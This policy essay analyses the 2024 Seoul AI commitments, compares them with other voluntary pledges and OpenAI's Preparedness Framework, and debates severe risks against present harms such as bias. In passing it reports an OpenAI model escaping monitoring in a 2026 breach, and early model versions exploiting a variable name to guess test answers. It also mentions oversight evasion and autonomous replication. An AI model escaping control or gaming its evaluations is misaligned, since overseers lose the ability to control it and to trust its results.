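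The Seoul Ministerial Statement followed on 22 May, supported by 27 countries and the European Union. The ministers wrote that it was "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks", including those from models already in use. They listed privacy and data protection among their principles for safety. Elsewhere they discussed copyright, employees' rights, AI's energy use and the interests of vulnerable groups.

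The ministers' two examples of severe risks, help with chemical or biological weapons and evasion of human oversight, are much narrower. The ministers mentioned "manipulation and deception" only as ways for a model to escape oversight, so a disinformation campaign that used AI to deceive voters would match neither example. But they did not present the examples as a complete list, so a company could still treat such a campaign as a severe risk.

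British publicity made the statement look narrower than it was. The UK government's closing press release for the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, listed thresholds for severe risks first among its main points and innovation and inclusivity last. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai had signed the companies' commitments the day before, but China did not join the ministers' statement, so the company's own government has not backed the ministers' examples.

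A second text for companies, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, covers disinformation. Fourteen companies launched it on 22 May at a side event, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). In the full text, available in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), they say they will pursue measures against the use of AI-generated content for "dis- and misinformation, which threatens democracy". They also stress that AI services should leave no one behind, and they promise services that improve daily life, especially for socially vulnerable groups.

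The words "bias" and "discrimination", however, do not appear in the Seoul commitments, the Declaration, its annex, the Ministerial Statement or the Business Pledge. None of the five mentions children either. The closest substitutes are general references to human rights and inclusion.

Inclusion is a poor substitute because it mostly concerns who benefits from AI, while discrimination concerns whom it treats unfairly. A company could do very well by the pledge's standards of inclusion by offering a hiring model free to small firms in poor regions, in every local language, even if the model ranked women below equally qualified men. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* found that questions remained after the summit about who was being included and which risks had priority.

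### How firm the promises are

Companies made their firmest promises about severe risks. They promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France, so anyone could check whether they had. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists signatories that had published a framework and six others that had not yet done so. A similar list for research on societal risks would be impossible, because the companies promised no particular study and set no date. The UK government offered up to £8.5 million in grants for research into protecting society from AI risks, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*.

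The Ministerial Statement covers the widest range of harms but does not bind companies, because none of them signed it. Ministers only "encourage" organisations to assess, prevent, mitigate and remedy adverse impacts. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise to reduce risks but promise no remedy to people whom a model has already harmed.

The Business Pledge falls between the two. Its signatories commit to setting up internal policies for finding risks and responding to safety incidents. The commitment is definite, but it has no deadline and does not require them to publish the policies. Their promise on disinformation is weaker. They "will work towards" labelling methods "where appropriate", whereas the Seoul signatories promise to develop and deploy them. According to The Korea Times, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, said the companies had agreed to implement measures to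 identify AI-generated content with watermarks, which goes further than the pledge's text.

The pledge's signatories say they will work to develop AI responsibly in line with several other initiatives, including the Hiroshima code. That code covers bias, privacy and children, so a critic could in principle use the pledge to hold a company such as Kakao to it. The link is loose, because the pledge leaves the code's qualifier "as appropriate" unchanged.

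### Which companies promised what

Eight companies signed both the Seoul commitments and the Business Pledge. The table also includes the White House commitments because they contain the promise on bias that the Seoul texts lack. It includes later signatories too, such as Cisco, which joined the pledge in August 2024, and the four companies that MLex (2025) reported joining the Seoul commitments: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai.

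| Companies | White House commitments (testing for bias) | Seoul commitments (thresholds for severe risks) | Business Pledge (measures against disinformation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No |
| Naver, Samsung Electronics | No | Yes | Yes |
| G42, Magic, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai, 01.ai | No | Yes | No |
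| Adobe, Salesforce | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cisco, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, SK Telecom | No | No | Yes |
| Apple, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability | Yes | No | No |

Six companies made promises in all three areas, so the Seoul wording mattered least for them. Someone who found bias in a new OpenAI model could still cite the White House text. Adobe's combination also makes some sense, because a maker of image software has more reason to worry about stereotypes and fake photographs than about pathogens.

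The eight companies that signed only the Seoul commitments promised the public a framework for severe risks and a label on AI-made sound and images, but no test for bias. Some of them may have made other promises outside these three texts. The eight include companies from China, France, the United Arab Emirates and the United States, so the gap isn't limited to one country.

Meta did not sign the Business Pledge, although it owns Facebook and Instagram, where false content can reach a very large audience. Its absence doesn't show much, because the list may partly reflect who took part in the launch event. The launch took place at a forum in Seoul, and six of the fourteen original signatories were South Korean. Meta had also promised to label AI-made sound and images in both the White House and Seoul commitments, which are firmer on labelling than the Business Pledge.

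## Why Seoul narrowed, and the case for pledges limited to severe risks

The Seoul commitments do not explain why their thresholds cover only severe risks, so the reasons must be partly inferred. The strongest evidence is for a division of labour, since the UK government had decided that its own summit, six months earlier, would leave bias and misinformation to other bodies. There is also fairly good evidence that the Seoul text followed safety frameworks that three companies had already written. Two other explanations are plausible but mostly inferred. Thresholds may suit some risks better than others, and companies from very different countries may find it easier to agree about weapons than about fairness.

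### The division of labour at Bletchley

The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), begins with a broad definition of AI safety that covers physical, psychological and economic harm to anyone from a single person to the whole world. For the summit, however, the government chose two kinds of risk: misuse, for example using AI to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control.

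The government left risks such as misinformation, bias and mass automation to other forums and to domestic policy, but said it did not want to minimise them. It mentioned work at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, and in Britain a white paper on AI regulation. The summit was meant to add to that work without duplicating it.

This explanation has the best support because the government gave its reason in writing and then co-hosted Seoul. It also fits how the Seoul documents divided the subject, since the companies' text covered thresholds while the ministers' statement covered privacy and employees' rights. But the Bletchley introduction predates the Seoul commitments by almost seven months, so it shows only what one of the two hosts thought beforehand.

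The division of labour had a gap, because the home governments of three companies that signed at Seoul had no seat in several of the forums that were supposed to handle bias. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists nine countries at Bletchley that did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental forum. They include China and the United Arab Emirates, the home countries of the three companies (Zhipu.ai, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute).

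Delegates at Bletchley did not entirely accept the division either. On the first day, the countries attending agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which set out a shared view of frontier AI's risks and opportunities and said that the companies developing it had a particularly strong responsibility. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), participants saw misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. But some also suggested that societal risks might urgently threaten democracy, human rights and equality, and participants wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy as future ones. Many civil society groups, most of which were not invited, criticized the summit's scope more sharply.

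Britain did not apply the division to all of its own work either. The AI Safety Institute it launched at the summit was to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Britain seems to have chosen the narrow scope to suit what a two-day meeting could usefully negotiate, but the Seoul text later applied it to promises with no end date.

### Company frameworks as a template

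The main promise at Seoul also built on Bletchley. Seven companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published their safety policies a few days before the Bletchley summit. According to the UK government's summary, participants there pushed all frontier developers to write and publish such policies. At Seoul, doing so became a commitment. In its closing press release, the UK government said that leading developers would publish safety frameworks "unless they have already done so", which shows that officials had existing ones in mind.

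METR counts three companies that had released detailed frameworks before the Seoul summit: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three frameworks focus on dangerous capabilities and set out thresholds, safeguards and conditions for halting development or deployment. The Seoul commitments include nearly the same steps in nearly the same order.

Given the resemblance, the drafters probably borrowed from the companies' frameworks, though both groups could also have drawn on the same discussions. The frameworks explain the structure of the Seoul text better than they explain why it omits particular harms. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy, and it was still in force when the company signed at Seoul. A drafter who copied that list would have included something close to disinformation. All three frameworks also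 covered biological weapons, which the Seoul text leaves out.

### What thresholds need, and who had to agree

A threshold is useful only if a company can tell how close a model is to it and knows what to do when the model gets there. At Bletchley, participants agreed that common safety standards should be scientifically measurable. Some suggested "gates", under which a developer whose model reached a certain level of capability would have to prove it safe before deploying it. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, said after Seoul that the companies' task was to set thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models".

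Thresholds seem to suit weapons well because, at least in principle, a model either can or cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen. Discrimination comes in degrees, and a hiring model will probably show some difference between groups however carefully its developer trains it, so the company would have to decide how much is too much. A drafter who had already decided on thresholds might therefore have left bias out for practical reasons. This is an inference from the form of the promise, and there is some evidence against it. British officials had suggested a threshold for fraud, which also comes in degrees, only seven months before Seoul.

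The explanation based on geography has the least support. CSIS noted that every country at Bletchley had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and expected them to agree fairly easily on measures against dangerous biological agents. Cybersecurity was more delicate. The discussion seemed to stay on attacks by non-state groups, although many in Washington worried more about China, which had been hard to bring into the talks. Ministers at Seoul were similarly careful, since their example of a severe risk concerned "non-state actors" seeking chemical or biological weapons.

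The same thing could happen among companies. A firm in Abu Dhabi and a firm in Paris can both condemn bioterrorism, but a promise about fairness depends on which groups deserve protection, and their home countries may disagree about that.

This explanation only partly fits what governments did at Seoul. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates joined the ministers' statement, including its passages on privacy and vulnerable groups, so a mixed group of governments could agree on more than weapons. China took part in the discussions but did not join the statement, even though it had already renounced the biological weapons that the statement mentions. The companies' text does not mention weapons at all, which is odd if they were the easy subject to agree on.

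None of the four explanations accounts for that omission very well. One possibility, also an inference, is that referring to "severe risks" without listing them let every company sign and then decide for itself what to track. OpenAI later removed persuasion from its list, and the Seoul text gave nobody grounds to object.

### The case for severe risks alone

Whatever the drafters' reasons, there is a serious case for limiting such pledges to severe risks. Societies usually learn to handle dangerous products from accidents. A company sells a car with bad brakes, people die, courts and regulators respond, and the next car is safer. Almost everyone survives to benefit from the lesson. But the first engineered epidemic could kill too many people for society to rely on learning from it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) warns that if models allowed people to create new pathogens as bad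 as the worst known ones, millions could die, with few safeguards available to society. Precautions would therefore have to be ready before the first case, which means spending money to prevent something that has never happened.

Waiting is especially risky with AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the Bletchley summit, explained that nobody could reliably predict which new capabilities a larger model would gain, and that users often found capabilities that tests before release had missed. Developers can also misjudge their own systems. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot take them back when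 someone discovers a dangerous capability.

The argument holds even if catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an AI-assisted epidemic that killed ten million people. That would average ten thousand deaths a year, enough to justify expensive precautions. The weakness is that these numbers are made up, and nobody has good ones to replace them. The British discussion paper itself acknowledged that some experts thought some of the risks were overstated.

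A second argument is that a voluntary promise could add more to existing law on weapons than on discrimination. In 2023, many countries already banned employers from rejecting women because they were women, but on this view developers had no legal duty to check whether their chatbots could help someone make a weapon. Some participants in Canada's consultation made a similar point when they objected to a code that repeated existing statutes.

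International treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, so it goes too far to say that no law covered catastrophic risks. But the law does not seem to have required AI developers to test their models and, if necessary, hold them back. That gap has since narrowed. California and the European Union now have requirements that cover catastrophic or "systemic" risks, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet them. The argument from law is therefore weaker now than it was in 2024, though how well existing law deals with discrimination by AI is a separate question.

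The third argument is that a long list of risks weakens a promise, because stopping work on a model is expensive. OpenAI found this in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest cyber threshold in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

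A company might accept such costs for a few grave dangers but not for every item on the Hiroshima code's list. If governments insisted on the whole list, it would probably ask for softer wording. The texts fit this pattern. The Hiroshima code has the longest list and qualifies every item with "as appropriate", while the Seoul commitments have no list but include a firm promise to hold models back. Four texts are too few to prove much, but OpenAI gives a related reason for its own high bar, saying that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size.

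Dilution is mainly a reason to keep a short list of harms that can stop a release. It is a weaker objection to testing for other harms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on self-harm, risks to teenagers and unauthorised purchases alongside weapons and hacking, and the company still gave the model its most serious cyber rating.

### OpenAI's test, applied to pathogens and to hiring

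OpenAI has turned much of this reasoning into a published test, which it says Meta's framework partly inspired. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates meets all five criteria in the table below. It measures that capability in its new frontier models and promises not to release a model that crosses a threshold until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. Unlike the Seoul text, the framework defines its key term, "severe harm", as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

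The last two columns apply the criteria to a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon and to the hiring model that ranks women below equally qualified men.

| Criterion | What it requires | Help with biological weapons | Biased hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Met | Met only if use is very wide |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Met, through indirect tests | Met, at least for the bias itself |
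| Severe | A plausible way to cause harm on the scale OpenAI defines | Met | Not met at one employer; arguable across a whole economy |
| Net new | An outcome that someone with the tools of about 2021 could not achieve at the same scale or cost | Met | Not met at one employer; arguable if one model screens applicants for thousands |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Met | Not met |

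Measurability is only a limited reason to favour weapons risks, because OpenAI cannot watch a novice build a weapon and tests related skills instead. In one test, the model answers 156 questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures that biologists wrote up from their own experience. Astra scored 48%, above OpenAI's warning level of 36%, which is the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with doctorates. In another test, for a higher level of danger, the model predicts how well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of various mammals. OpenAI chose the warning level for that test after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called the choice "difficult".

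Such tests can also go wrong for mundane reasons. OpenAI retired a test on protein binding partly because some early versions of the model had inferred how many correct answers to expect from a variable whose name included "single_true".

Testing the hiring model would be much simpler. A researcher could give it thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the rankings. This would measure the discrimination directly, while a prediction about bat viruses is several steps away from an attack. A company would still have to decide how large a gap between men's and women's rankings is too large, but OpenAI faced a similar decision about the viruses and asked experts.

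The hiring model would not count as a severe risk if only one employer used it, but widespread use could cause larger losses. If biased models cost 20 million workers $5,000 a year each, the workers' losses would total $100 billion a year, or $200 billion over two years. However, much of the money that women lost would go to the men hired in their place. OpenAI does not specify in its definition whether "economic damage" means the victims' losses or the loss to the economy as a whole, which could determine whether widespread hiring bias counts as severe.

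The "net new" criterion is the most obvious obstacle, because prejudiced recruiters and crude screening software could already produce the same outcome in 2021. But scale matters under OpenAI's wording. A woman turned down by one prejudiced recruiter could once apply elsewhere and be judged by someone else. If thousands of employers use the same model, she may face the same bias in every application. Whether that is new depends on how many employers already used the same screening software in 2021.

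The last criterion excludes even widespread hiring bias. The harm builds up over months and years, which gives developers time to retrain the model, employers time to stop using it, and courts time to award compensation. Money cannot fully replace a lost career, but it can make up for part of the damage, which no remedy can do for people who have died.

This exclusion is justified for a rule about stopping development, because it reserves the most drastic measure for cases where nobody can wait for evidence. But it is a poor reason to promise nothing about bias, because people can correct a slow harm only if they find out about it. A rejected job applicant sees her own rejection but not the pattern across thousands of employers, so a harm that is easy to remedy in theory could continue for years. A company can therefore reasonably leave widespread bias out of its thresholds only if it also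 tests for bias and publishes what it finds. OpenAI promised roughly that in the White House commitments, which Mistral AI and xAI never signed.

OpenAI's test also excludes some risks that nearly everyone would call catastrophic. In April 2025 the company moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a new set of "research categories", which it still studies. It said it did so because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. Autonomous replication is also a research category, because OpenAI thinks its account of how the harm would happen is not mature enough. Yet ministers at Seoul had given autonomous replication as an example of how a model might evade human oversight. This is a problem for the argument that narrow pledges concentrate on the worst outcomes, because requiring good measurements can exclude a huge risk as easily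 as a small one.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its safety framework in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. Since then, no persuasion test result has been grounds for holding back a model under the framework's thresholds.

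OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead handle persuasion through the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and mentions the company's support for state bills on labelling the origin of AI content. These measures mostly address how people use a model after its release. They may well catch a propaganda campaign, but they don't set a level of persuasiveness above which OpenAI would not release a model.

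The framework says that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria" without saying which criterion they fail. They probably meet the last one. If a fake recording on the eve of a close election changed the result, the effect would be immediate and very hard to undo, because countries rarely rerun elections. Persuasion risks more likely fail on severity. OpenAI counts deaths, grave injuries and financial losses, so the loss of a fair election would not count unless it led to one of those.

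*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI left persuasion out because it was thinking of mundane, reversible cases, and that the threat will not stay that way. A model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything would be a different kind of danger from a cheap source of propaganda. The commentary also objects that OpenAI removed "unknown unknowns", which were a separate category in the first version. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework once a new danger becomes known. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from irreversibility, because it could be too late to add an irreversible harm to the list after it appears.

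The framework still tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used all three in July 2026 and rated the new models "High" in the first two. In September, Astra became the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework again, but the announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security, and did not mention persuasion.

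Regulation has brought manipulation back into OpenAI's list of risks. OpenAI's separate document for regulators covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference and influence operations, along with cyberattacks, CBRN and loss of control. It also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Even so, OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document has risk tiers for the other three risks, but in it OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

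Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists manipulation among its capability thresholds, next to CBRN weapons and loss of control, so not every company thinks manipulation is unsuitable for a threshold.

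## The case for naming present harms, and for refusing the split

Critics of narrow pledges object to what the pledges leave out, but rarely to testing whether AI models can help with weapons. They disagree about what should replace the narrow scope. Some want present harms to come first, while others think it is a mistake to choose between present harms and catastrophe.

### Harms that already have victims

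Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent an open letter to Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, lists Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main British and American trade union federations among the signatories. They complained that the summit focused too much on remote "existential risks". As examples of harm already happening, they cited algorithms firing workers, lenders profiling people unfairly by postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime.

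If an algorithm fires a worker, the worker can show the dismissal letter to a court or a journalist, who can investigate the case, but nobody can investigate an epidemic that hasn't happened. Davies and Birtwistle (2023) made this argument in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI. They wrote that there was good evidence that some systems tend to reproduce bias, whereas claims about extreme risks were difficult or impossible to prove. They warned that if summits concentrated on extreme risks, every AI system then in existence would in practice fall outside international oversight.

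The victims are also often people with little power. Davies and Birtwistle point out that realistic fake pornography overwhelmingly harms women, and that poor labour practices in the AI supply chain mainly affect low-income workers in the Global South. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist of technology, add routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, and wage theft through management software. Their Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, also describes the repetitive and often traumatic work of labelling data so that chatbots produce less toxic text.

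The drafters of a voluntary pledge may worry most about dangers they face themselves. An engineered epidemic could kill a technology executive or a minister, but neither is likely to lose a benefit payment because of faulty software. Kate Bell of the TUC, the British union federation, complained that working people were not represented at the Bletchley summit.

The same imbalance can affect the tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published four days before the Seoul summit opened, drew on interviews with dozens of specialists in AI testing and in the safety rules of other industries. It concluded that existing tests favoured some kinds of risk over others and were particularly poor at assessing effects on minoritised communities. A company that promised to look for bias might therefore lack good ways to find it.

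### The trouble with "frontier"

Many of these critics thought the word "frontier" helped companies avoid scrutiny of the products they were already selling. Andrew Strait, then an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from regulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* traces the term to an OpenAI white paper of July 2023. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as models more capable than the most advanced existing ones.

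Read literally, that definition covers almost no model that anyone can use. A new model may exceed every existing one before its release, but once released, it is itself an existing model. Davies and Birtwistle noted that some in the industry were already claiming that no model in use counted as frontier. The July 2023 White House text had much the same problem.

The British government's definition, which the Seoul commitments follow, also includes models that match the most advanced ones. This answers part of Strait's objection, because a leading model stays covered after its release. But the model can still fall outside the definition once rivals overtake it, even if millions of people use it.

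Davies and Birtwistle also raised an objection that no definition of "frontier" would answer. They argued that risk depends heavily on where people use a model, not just on its capability. A mediocre model that screens benefit claims for a whole country could easily do more damage than a brilliant one in a laboratory. This is a good argument against using capability to decide which systems deserve any scrutiny, but a weaker one against thresholds for biological weapons, where capability is a large part of the danger.

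Attention to future models may also strengthen the companies that build them. Kak (2023), in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, told ministers and executives at Bletchley that they risked entrenching a handful of firms whose business model had already caused serious privacy and safety harms. The critics also included Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that had signed the White House commitments. He complained of a focus on "a small basket of speculative risks", according to Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*. Stability had a commercial interest in the subject, since Brooks also wanted governments to protect competition in AI.

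### Bender and Hanna's harder line

Bender and Hanna go further than the open letter. They regard talk of extinction as hype that directs regulators towards imaginary scenarios. According to Horgan's summary of their book in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, stories of doom imply that AI has extraordinary powers, so the public must trust its makers to keep everyone safe.

Their criticism of the White House commitments is only half right. They fairly called the promises "toothless", because nobody could enforce them. They also complained that the companies hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasising real ones, but the companies had promised to give bias and discrimination significant attention in their testing. That complaint would have suited the Seoul commitments better, but those were made after the article appeared.

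Bender and Hanna's view of the technology has also held up poorly. They wrote that language models could not reason, and dismissed the idea of machines going rogue as a fantasy. In January 2026, Bender was still more concerned about immediate risks, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). OpenAI's Hugging Face breach that July was far from destroying humanity, but it was a real lapse of control.

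The case for naming present harms doesn't depend on her scepticism, though. A man the police arrest because of faulty facial recognition has the same complaint whether or not another AI system could help someone build a weapon.

### Critics who wanted rules more than a better list

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objected instead that the White House had given no method for holding the companies accountable for their commitments. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) acknowledges that the commitments covered research on bias and privacy violations. But EPIC wanted Congress and federal regulators to set enforceable rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and civil rights.

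Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another American advocacy group, was more favorable. She called the announcement a welcome step but wanted enforceable measures against harms to individuals, "including bias and discrimination", according to Common Dreams (2023). In the same report, Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher known for his work on human extinction, also welcomed the commitments as a modest step, with more to follow. Givens and Ord had very different fears, but both saw the voluntary promises as only a start.

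Reactions to Seoul were similar. Adam Cantwell-Corn, who had helped organise the open letter, told Computer Weekly that the discussions had widened to include more known harms, and pointed to British grants for research on AI's effects across society. But he called voluntary self-regulation "a classic play by powerful industries" to put off effective rules. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute said companies held all the leverage in a voluntary system because they could walk away. He wanted regulators to have the power to block AI products from the market, as they can with medicines.

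Neither man was praising the companies' own commitments. The wider discussion that Cantwell-Corn welcomed was mostly among governments, so it produced little that he could hold a particular company to.

### The reply: vague pledges and existing law

Defenders of a narrow pledge can accept nearly everything these critics say about the victims and still doubt that a voluntary pledge is the right way to help them. A pledge that names many harms tends to be vague about each. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, for example, support the Hiroshima code but concede that its "lack of specificity currently limits its practical utility".

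Existing law already covers many present harms, as some participants in Canada's consultation argued. A developer's promise to pay "significant attention" to bias would not strengthen a rejected job applicant's case in court. Among the critics, twelve organisations and experts who attended Bletchley signed the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023), which called for "real enforcement of existing laws" first, with new rules where necessary.

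The reply also shows a tension in the critics' case. If voluntary promises are as weak as EPIC and Cantwell-Corn believe, naming discrimination in one would achieve little. Campaigners might do better to press for laws against discrimination by AI and for their enforcement.

But anyone who leaves discrimination out of a pledge because another process will handle it should at least check that the other process contains rules. Lilian Edwards, then a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, pointed out before Bletchley that the white paper to which the British government had referred its critics made no regulatory changes.

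### Harris and the full spectrum

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, argued against the division itself in a speech at the US Embassy in London on the first day of the Bletchley summit, which the White House published as *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She accepted that cyberattacks on a new scale and AI-designed biological weapons could endanger humanity and called for global action against them. She then said that other threats were already causing harm and also felt "existential" to many people.

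She described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father who is imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the man, the woman and the father's family. She also suggested that a flood of disinformation that leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction is existential for democracy. She concluded that AI safety must cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats against individuals, communities and institutions.

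Harris's argument uses "existential" in two senses. Losing health insurance can ruin or end a man's life, but it does not threaten humanity's survival. She therefore did not show that the two dangers are equally large, and a defender of the narrow scope could accept all her examples.

Her stronger point is that people ordinarily use "safety" to cover more than catastrophe. They call a toaster that gives electric shocks unsafe even if it can kill only one person at a time. If the term covered only catastrophe, the young father's imprisonment would not count as a failure of AI safety, however bad the software was.

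Harris also called the White House commitments a minimum baseline and an initial step, and said that without regulation, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing. CSIS described her speech as arguably a more diplomatic version of what many of the summit's critics were saying.

### Schaake's roundtable and the shared machinery

Participants in a roundtable at the summit made a related argument on the same day. The group, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, discussed what happens as society adopts frontier AI. It found that known frontier AI already posed societal risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The UK government published the group's conclusions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries it issued as host and not as its own policy.

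Participants in the roundtable on loss of control concluded that the models of the time posed no existential risk, but they could not rule one out for future models. Schaake's group used stronger language about the present, but it was describing threats to institutions and rights rather than to humanity's survival.

The group also proposed that tests include societal measures, take account of where people use a system, continue over time, and follow whole workflows instead of fixed sets of questions. For the hiring model, such a test would track applications from the first upload to the recruiter's final choice. Unlike a test of the model alone, it might show that recruiters correct the model's bias, or that they trust the ranking and make the bias worse.

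Schaake also signed the civil society communique, as did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks. The signatories argued that a society without the institutions and laws to handle today's problems would be underprepared for future ones. Davies and Birtwistle likewise wrote that AI safety "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release, accountability for developers and public involvement help with many risks at once.

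This argument is convincing for some regulatory tools. An office with legal power to inspect a model after it gives bad medical advice could use the same power when a model gives dangerous advice about pathogens. The argument is less convincing for specialised work, because comparing job applications doesn't teach anyone to judge a laboratory procedure.

### How small harms could add up to a catastrophe

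Davies and Birtwistle argue that the remedies overlap. The philosopher Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that the harms themselves may be connected. She uses "existential risk" to mean the possibility of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover.

She distinguishes two ways AI might cause this. In a *decisive* catastrophe, one extremely capable system causes sudden and overwhelming damage. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society over time until it can no longer survive a shock it would once have withstood. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, in which each emission is minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

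Her main illustration is an imagined world in 2040, and the path to collapse runs roughly like this:

1. Different AI systems cause limited damage in different places. Fake media make it hard to agree on basic facts, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens more closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
2. The damage spreads through the connections between the economy, politics and the military. Governments expand surveillance, for instance, citizens resist, and governments respond with still more surveillance.
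3. The harms make each other worse. People who have lost their jobs and no longer trust the news are easier to turn against one another, and a divided public finds it harder to agree on help for the unemployed.
4. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, so each new problem adds to the instability instead of prompting a repair.
5. A shock arrives. In Kasirzadeh's story, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust blocks a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

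For this to happen, the harms must, among other things, *interact* rather than just occur at the same time. Suppose that a huge blackout had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing permanent collapse in a society that trusted official information, and a 1 in 100 chance in one that didn't. Restoring trust would then cut the risk of collapse by 90% without preventing any cyberattacks. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 in both societies, disinformation would still be harmful but wouldn't affect the risk of collapse. These numbers are invented, and nobody has real ones.

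The damage must also outpace repair. Societies adapt to new harms, as banks do when they add checks against cloned voices, so a steady stream of incidents need not leave a society weaker each year. There must also be a threshold past which failures cause more failures. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still need better ways to recognise such thresholds and to model how the risks combine, and suggests computer simulations as a next step.

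The collapse must also be worldwide and permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that damage can spread quickly, but the world recovered from most of the disruption, so the example does little to support the claim that a collapse would be irreversible.

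Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider the accumulative path less plausible than the decisive one. That is a fair point, because the best-known decisive story, about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, is also a thought experiment. But a lack of good evidence for either path does not make them equally likely.

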